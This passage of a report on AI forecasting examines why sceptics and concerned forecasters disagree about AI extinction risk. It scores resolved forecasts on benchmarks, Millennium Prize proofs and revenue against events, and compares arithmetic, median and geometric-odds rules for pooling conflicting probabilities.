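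The two camps would still give very different advice to someone planning for the next few decades. The difference may matter less for precautions that take a long time to prepare. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

### Explanations for the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project attributes much of the disagreement to views that have little to do with AI. The two camps started from different base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived so far. The concerned group pointed to the extinction of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both are facts about the past, and no further fact determines which of them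 advanced AI resembles more.

The camps' different levels of trust in arguments with many steps also mattered. Sceptics said that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong. One concerned participant replied that survival would require many things to go right. Suppose five independent conditions each have a 50% chance of going well. The probability of disaster is about 3% if disaster requires all five to go badly, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go well. The estimate depends almost entirely on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default, and the debate did not settle that.

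The forecasts also differed because the two camps disagreed about how quickly society would change. The sceptics expected long delays while companies adopted AI, engineers built capable robots and governments imposed limits. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned. This helps explain why the camps disagreed so much about the danger even though both were confident that such AI would exist by 2100.

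A study of public debate reached a partly similar diagnosis by a different route. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each guest's reasoning into premises, paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the claims on which each pair contradicted each other. They also identified root disagreements, which would remain even if the pair's other disputes were settled. For existential risk, the main types were:

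| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks humanity could be unable to recover from a single failure.

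Koçak and colleagues conclude from both their podcast study and the 2023 project that the disagreement is about causes and forecasts rather than moral values. The 2023 participants were asked mainly for forecasts, so it isn't surprising that they disagreed about those rather than values. The podcast study is more informative on this point because its speakers were free to argue about values, but it covers only what people chose to say in interviews, and language models filled in many of the unstated premises.

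The two studies are harder to reconcile on what could end the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can settle disputes about forecasts and research can narrow disputes about causes. The 2023 participants' disputes were mostly of these kinds, yet the best evidence they could think of that might emerge by 2030 would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

The podcast study also sorts every premise into a fixed set of types, none of which covers how much to trust a long argument. A sceptic who rejects a theory because nobody has tested it would probably be counted as disagreeing about causes. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so argument length was not the main difference between the sides.

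### Whether equally informed people should compromise

If two equally capable people have seen the same evidence and reached different probabilities, each should arguably move towards the other. At least one of them has probably made a mistake, and neither has a neutral reason to think it was the other. Similarly, if two equally reliable thermometers hang side by side and one reads 18 degrees while the other reads 24, it would be odd for the owner of one to trust it more just because it is theirs. On this view, a sceptic at 0.12% who regards a concerned participant at 20% as an equal should not remain at 0.12%.

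The argument for compromise assumes that the two people are equally reliable, which is hard to establish when neither superforecasters nor AI experts have a record on events like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Neither group can show that it is more reliable or that the other is equally reliable, which weakens the case for standing firm as well as the case for compromise.

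Compromise can also hide information. If all 22 participants had moved to the same figure out of respect for one another, readers might have mistaken the consensus for a discovery and would not have seen how much depends on the choice of base rate. Forecasters can avoid this by reporting two numbers, the one their own reasoning supports and the one they would act on after considering other people's views.

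Debate may have failed to bring the camps together because they began with different priors, meaning the probabilities they gave before considering a particular body of evidence. Evidence multiplies a person's odds, so people with different priors can remain far apart after seeing all of it.

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 0.01% chance that AI is dangerous, and Jonas thinks there is a 2% chance. They then see evidence that both consider ten times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it isn't. Ines moves to 0.1% and Jonas to 17%. They have shared all their information and agree on what it means, but Jonas's odds are still about 200 times Ines's, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 2 to 17 percentage points. Sharing information would have brought their estimates closer if they had disagreed because each knew things the other didn't.

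The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, reason perfectly and know each other's current probabilities (and each knows that the other knows, and so on), those probabilities must be equal, even if their evidence differs. People who keep disagreeing openly must therefore have different priors or reason imperfectly.

Karger and colleagues favour imperfect reasoning as an explanation for the disagreement in the XPT. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when their forecasts can't be proven wrong for decades. Strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, which fits this explanation. But different priors could produce the same pattern if people disagreed mainly about what very advanced AI would do.

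Another XPT result fits the idea of different priors better. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and biological threats. A general belief that civilisation is fragile would explain this, while knowledge of machine learning would not. The 2023 camps also started from broad priors of this kind, one from the slow pace of history and the other from the fate of less intelligent species. Priors and biased reasoning may well both contribute to the disagreement, but neither project's results show how much.

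If priors account for most of the gap, the 0.12% and 20% figures mainly reflect assumptions the participants already held, and another panel of similar people would probably reproduce both. An official choosing between the two would learn more by asking which base rate suits advanced AI, and why, than by counting how many experts hold each view. Most of the 2023 project's questions will resolve by the end of 2030, and their answers will show which camp better predicted the first few years, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should change anyone's forecast for 2100.

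## How forecasts about AI have compared with events

Some forecasts about AI have reached their target dates since 2022 and can now be compared with events. Most of these are about benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to test AI systems. A few are about mathematics, revenue or public opinion, and hardly any are about harm.

### The first resolved questions from XPT

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the 38 XPT questions, all forecast in 2022, that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes measured what AI could do. Three were scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to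 what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

AI did better than either group expected on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one view over another. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who began with even odds on which group better understood AI progress would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

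But the outcomes were not independent. Better language models raised the scores on all these tests, so anyone who underestimated the models in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would give a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' would give 1 in 32,000. It is more plausible that each group made one mistake, about the pace of AI progress, than that it had bad luck four separate times. If the four results amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only 2 to 4.

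Climate technology helps explain why the experts' advantage on AI did not carry over to the full set of 38 questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid technological change, and not only their knowledge of machine learning.

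Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules are hard to beat on such questions. The participants did, however, do much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But a forecaster can do well on questions like these by expecting little to change, and recognising the start of something unprecedented takes a different skill.

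### Forecasts for 2025 that were mostly right

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, as a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 shows. The website AI Digest collected the forecasts from 421 people around the start of 2025. A year later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
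|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some of those who explained their answers had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on such a test.

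The FrontierMath forecasts were less accurate than their combined median suggests. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. The combined median was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

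Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81%. That is good calibration, but it is based on only five outcomes. All the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same score, so one surprising result can make a large share of them miss at once.

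These forecasters differed from XPT's in ways that probably helped. They forecast one year ahead, while XPT's participants forecast up to three years ahead and did so before ChatGPT was released. They also expected unusually fast progress in AI, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and only about 15% reported more than five years of experience in AI. Their short-term forecasts were good in a year of fast progress, but would probably have been worse if progress had stalled. One year of results isn't enough to tell whether they were skilled or merely held the right general view at the right time.

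### Two Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows that even forecasts of a dramatic event can be hard to score. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panelists answered, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

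It took less than a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

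If these results count, the experts' forecasts for 2040 score as follows:

| Expert | Probability by 2040 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 30% | 0.49 |
| Median | 60% | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile | 81% | 0.04 |

The expert at the upper quartile has by far the best score, but the comparison is unfair to the others. A question with a 2040 deadline can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. For now, the only long-range forecasts that anyone can score are those about events that have already happened, and higher probabilities always score better on those.

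Suppose Kofi gives each of ten milestones a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and Mara gives each a 30% chance. Three happen in the first few years and the other seven never do. Early on, only those three can be scored, and Kofi's average Brier score is 0.16 to Mara's 0.49, where lower is better. In 2040, when all ten have resolved, Kofi's average is 0.30 and Mara's is 0.21. Kofi would have had the better score for more than a decade, even though Mara's forecasts were more accurate overall.

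The median expert's score of 0.16 also does not reflect an error of timing. That expert gave only a 10% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2027, and it happened in September 2026. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event occurs. Yet LEAP's 2027 question may still resolve "no", whatever AI has proved, because it requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must then agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

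The institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years, so it can't award one for either result before the autumn of 2028. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and quotes its president as saying that its rules date from "a pre-AI era". LEAP's wording requires a report, not a prize, so the institute could satisfy it sooner. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has drafted a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis of about 900 pages. If that draft is correct, some of the specialists may doubt that AI was needed to prove the hypothesis.

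Many of LEAP's panelists lowered their forecasts because of the two-year rule. The superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed about this question gave 2% for 2027, since any solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% will score 0.0004 or 0.96, depending on how the organisers interpret one sentence of their rules. The early forecasts reflect views about both AI and how quickly a committee works, so a poor score on them doesn't prove that the forecaster misjudged AI.

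Later forecasters had less of an excuse. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

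Some of the reasons forecasters gave in 2025 held up better than others. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and several doubted that current kinds of AI could produce the new concepts required. Those with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 claim that Google DeepMind was close to solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year and a half. A different company solved it only about two months after that period ended, so forecasters who trusted the claim scored well partly by luck.

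### Other forecasts of what AI can do

Some of LEAP's benchmark forecasts have simply been wrong. In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on that post that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The median forecasts therefore amounted to about two problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030. They were still years too late, but a score based on so few problems is a noisy measure of ability.

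LEAP's forecasts about time horizons were out of date almost as quickly. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. In the survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. For the experts' forecast to be right, the record could rise by only about 10% more in the more than seven months left in the year.

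Those forecasts can't be scored before the year ends, and METR's newer results are hard to compare with them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, which METR measured on new, harder tasks. A model's 50% horizon is also much longer than its 80% horizon. In April, the leading figures were about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%.

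In the summer of 2025, LEAP's experts expected the best score on FrontierMath to rise from 19% that April to 75% by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. o3 had scored about 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests, so the best score rose by roughly 22 points within a year. At that pace it would pass 75% in the middle of 2027. Scores often rise more slowly as the easier problems run out, but a forecast of 75% in 2030 now looks low, especially since AI has solved far harder mathematical problems.

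The milestones in the 2023 researcher survey are harder to check, because nobody has the job of deciding when AI has reached them. The researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model (adapt it with extra training) without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch, and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's. The first has probably happened already. RE-Bench includes a task that involves fine-tuning a small language model, and by the end of 2025 an AI system's average score on most of the benchmark's tasks was higher than that of human experts. Checking the song milestone would require a blind listening test, and the result would depend on the choice of musician and listeners.

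The same survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect, so the researchers' most dramatic prediction would barely affect their record.

### Revised forecasts as evidence

How people revise their forecasts also reveals something about the forecasts' quality, long before the outcome is known. Between the 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level that LEAP's panelists expected AI to reach on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but only 0.07 among the public. The outcome that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century"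 in 2026.

Coherent forecasters don't expect new evidence to raise or lower their probabilities on average. If Lena's estimate is 30% but she thinks next year's news is equally likely to leave it unchanged or raise it to 50%, she should say 40% today. The news would then be equally likely to raise or lower her estimate by 10 percentage points.

The balance depends on the size of revisions as well as their frequency. Someone who puts a disaster at 5% might see a 90% chance that their estimate will fall to 2% and a 10% chance that it will rise to 32%, which still gives a weighted average of 5%. This person will usually revise down a little and occasionally revise up a lot, without having made a mistake.

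If HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year, each year that passes without it makes the median date one year later. A panel that learned nothing new after 2022 should have moved from 2060 to about 2061, so the shift to 2047 amounts to about 14 years rather than 13.

In older predictions, the expected date of human-level AI seems to have moved later as time passed. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Predictions that AI was 20 years away were made decades apart, and the early ones had already proved wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a round number of years, but it is weak evidence about recent surveys, in which the expected date has been coming closer.

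When a panel keeps revising its forecasts in the same direction, it is probably responding too little to each piece of news, and a reader could improve on its forecasts by moving them further in that direction. The recent revisions only partly support this explanation, because ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and one large surprise can change a whole field's forecasts even if everyone had been reasoning well. The two surveys also had different respondents. LEAP's standing panel is a better test, but it has repeated this question only once so far.

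Readers and forecasters can also go too far when they try to anticipate the next revision. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that METR's longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. But METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original 24. METR's new tasks are harder, so Cotra may still have been right in March, but the January forecast no longer looks clearly wrong.

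The difficulty arises partly because the March estimate was very uncertain. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks available. A forecaster who treats such a figure as exact will revise too much. Something similar happened with FrontierMath, where forecasts made after o3's announcement were too high.

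### Revenue, investment and everyday use

Forecasts of how widely people will use AI and how much they will pay for it have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Participants in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the participants' 80% ranges contained it, the worst result in the survey.

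An outdated baseline caused some of this error. The survey gave the companies' latest revenue as $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, so even people who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else underestimated how much customers would spend.

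Participants made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much other people think about it.

The revenue forecast looks much worse than the benchmark forecasts partly because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a high forecast can't be many percentage points too low. The error on Cybench looks larger when measured by the share of tasks AI failed. Forecasters expected 38% and the actual share was 18%, so they were wrong by a factor of about two, as they were about revenue.

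LEAP's experts expected private investment in AI to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, or about 12% a year. The data series used for this forecast covers only certain investments in private companies. It leaves out listed companies, their own research spending and most data centres, so only later figures from the same series, and not the huge sums in news reports about AI infrastructure, can show whether the forecast was too low.

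More revenue doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do as much real work as its benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than METR's results imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly than predicted by either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. This is probably because, as Lee explains, benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks depend on other people, change as the work proceeds and may have no agreed standard of success.

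A forecaster who was right about benchmarks could still overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on the economy. AI can generate a lot of revenue by helping with parts of a job long before it can do the whole job. A planner interested in employment or productivity should look for a record of forecasts about those outcomes, but that record is still very short.

### What the record implies about catastrophe

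No forecast of an AI catastrophe has had a real test. The earliest deadlines in XPT and LEAP are in 2030, and both panels gave such low probabilities for that year that if no catastrophe occurs, there will be little evidence about which panel was more accurate.

The closest resolved questions are about the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The 2025 survey asked whether the company's ratings would rise during the year. The median participant gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge by. Forecasters were most wrong about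 weapons. Many argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, which seems to have been correct, but they didn't expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. That help could contribute to a disaster, but the forecasters' mistake about it shows little about how likely anyone is to use it or how well defences would work.

Researchers had hoped to get around this lack of evidence by identifying the forecasters who are most accurate in the short run and looking at their long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with XPT, dividing participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and comparing the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

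That result rules out a simple argument that the best forecasters are the sceptics, or that they are the worried ones. It doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant, because participants' scores on 38 questions partly reflect luck, which hides any real connection between skill and beliefs. The questions also covered subjects as different as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

The 2025 survey, which had more questions about AI, gave a similar result. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the benchmarks, with a small and statistically insignificant advantage for the later group. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's organisers suggest that since participants were about right on benchmarks, we might naively conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030. But the benchmark results fit the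 later forecasts about as well, since people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much high scores matter.

Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters with a good record can have more influence. They call extending this to long-range questions an open problem. Such tournaments would be most useful for decisions that depend on the next year or two of AI progress.

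Even a generous reading of the existing record would only modestly change estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose an official gives equal weight to XPT's median superforecaster, who put extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and its median AI expert, who put it at 3%, for an average of 1.7%. The official then assumes that whichever group was better at forecasting benchmarks is also better at forecasting extinction. If the four AI outcomes favour the experts by 3 to 1, the average rises to 2.3%. If they favour them by 65 to 1, it rises to 3.0%, still less than double the original average.

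## How to combine forecasts that conflict

An official setting a budget may need a single probability even when forecasters disagree. One way to get it is pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one. The 2023 project on AI risk is a hard case because it deliberately brought together opposing camps. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants.

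### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The median is the same, because with an even number of forecasters it is the midpoint of the middle two answers.

To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root (where n is the number of forecasters) and converts the result back to a probability:

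- 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
- 0.12% is odds of 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012
- √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173
- 0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

Nobody's forecast has changed, but the choice of rule alone moves the pooled probability about sixfold, from 10% to 1.7%.

The rules also respond differently when one person gives a different answer. The top row below pools the five invented forecasts of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 40%, and each of the other rows changes one of them:

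| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 9.9% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 40% becomes 80% | 17.9% | 2% | 4.6% |
| 0.5% becomes 0.0005% | 9.8% | 2% | 0.8% |

A few high answers dominate a mean because no probability can fall below zero. The 40% answer is 38 points above the median, while an answer of zero would be only two points below it. The geometric mean of odds averages them on a logarithmic scale, which has no floor, so one very low answer can pull the result down a long way, and an answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%.

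### The assumptions behind each rule

The mean is the right rule if one forecaster has the correct analysis, the others add nothing to it, and nobody can tell which one is correct. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.) An official who thinks the sceptics and the concerned group are equally likely to be right should calculate 50% × 0.12% + 50% × 20%, which is the mean. The official would average estimates of expected deaths in the same way.

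The post also points out that geometric means of odds can break the laws of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to about 97%. Rescaling them brings the total to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

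The best theoretical argument for the geometric mean concerns new evidence. Suppose both camps see evidence that they consider ten times likelier if an AI catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The sceptics' 0.12% becomes 1.2% and the concerned group's 20% becomes 71%. An analyst can pool the old forecasts and then apply the evidence, or wait for the new forecasts and pool those:

| Rule | Pool, then apply the evidence | Apply the evidence, then pool |
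|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 53% | 36% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

Only the geometric mean gives the same answer whether forecasts are updated before or after they are combined, a property known as external Bayesianity. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change how much weight each group gets. The concerned group considered this evidence much more likely than the sceptics did, so seeing it is a reason to trust that group more. Adjusting the weights to reflect this raises the combined forecast from 36% to 53%.

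Commenters on the post report that the median and the geometric mean of odds have both been more accurate than the mean on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. One commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a rule that responds strongly to extreme forecasts does better. That may explain the results on ordinary questions, but it is a weak reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds for a catastrophe by 2100, because an extreme forecast about 2100 may not necessarily come from someone with later news.

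You can't tell from the numbers alone whether an unusual answer reflects a mistake or knowledge the others lack. Another commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd. Someone replied by imagining the same ten answers to the question of whether a person will soon catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found that it occurs in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so only the tenth answer is worth considering.

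The median works well when most people in a group are roughly right and the extreme answers are careless. It is unstable when the group splits in two. If 51 people say 95% and 49 say 5%, the median is 95%. If two of the 51 change sides, the median drops to 5%, while the mean moves only from about 51% to 49%.

All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is wrong when forecasters hold independent evidence. Two experts who both start at 50% and separately find evidence that takes them to 25% have each found 3-to-1 evidence against the event. Together that is 9-to-1 evidence, so the combined probability should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. The 2023 camps had largely shared their evidence and differed more in their starting probabilities, so multiplying their evidence would count much of it twice.

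For a budget decision, the mean is the easiest of these rules to justify, provided the official thinks the people with high forecasts are as likely to be right as everyone else. An official who suspects the highest forecasts are exaggerated has a reason to prefer the median or the geometric mean, and should say so.

### Averaging curves instead of single numbers

Forecasts of dates need an extra step because each forecaster has a curve of probabilities over time. For the 2023 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each forecaster's answers and took the arithmetic mean of the curves at each year. If one curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2040 and another gives 70%, their average is 40%.

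A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Epoch AI also used gamma distributions to fill gaps in published forecasts, and expected them to misstate respondents' beliefs in some important ways. But the pooling rule affected the survey's average curve more than the fitting did.

Adamczewski tried several alternatives. Averaging people's dates fails because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The median answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 70, but the mean was about 784,000. The geometric mean of odds also fails, because at almost any year some of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents gave exactly those answers.

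One remedy is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen. Adamczewski found that the published mean curve looks roughly like a geometric mean in which answers below 10% count as 10% and answers above 90% count as 90%. Those limits drastically alter the views of researchers whom the survey had asked to name their 10% and 90% years.

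The median of the curves was the only other workable option. It starts lower than the mean curve and later overtakes it, so it gives a narrower range of dates. Adamczewski preferred the median for a forecast combining HLMI and full automation of labor, but had very little confidence that it improved on the mean. The combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. Merging the two questions is also debatable. It stops people from quoting only the earlier date, as six of the seven citing papers that gave either date had done, but it hides how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

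A pooled curve may not match any forecaster's view. If 50 people are sure AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and another 50 are sure it will arrive between 2090 and 2100, the mean of their curves rises to 50% by 2040, stays flat until 2090 and then rises to 100% by 2100. A headline that AGI has "a 50% chance by 2065" would be accurate, but readers would probably conclude that forecasters expect it around then, even though all 100 rule out the 2060s. The survey's real forecasts of full automation by 2080 and 2100 split in much the same way.

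Averaging the dates would be worse, since it would produce a confident forecast of 2060 to 2070. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a similar example with two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps with neither.

Pooling whole distributions can also improve a single best guess. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the average of the medians was typically about one and a half times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted pool. This is a good reason to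 ask forecasters for a range as well as a central date.

### Weighting forecasters by tested performance

Analysts can also give more weight to forecasters who have done well on a test. The best-known way to do this is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers have used it to estimate volcanic hazards, the melting of ice sheets and the burden of food-borne disease.

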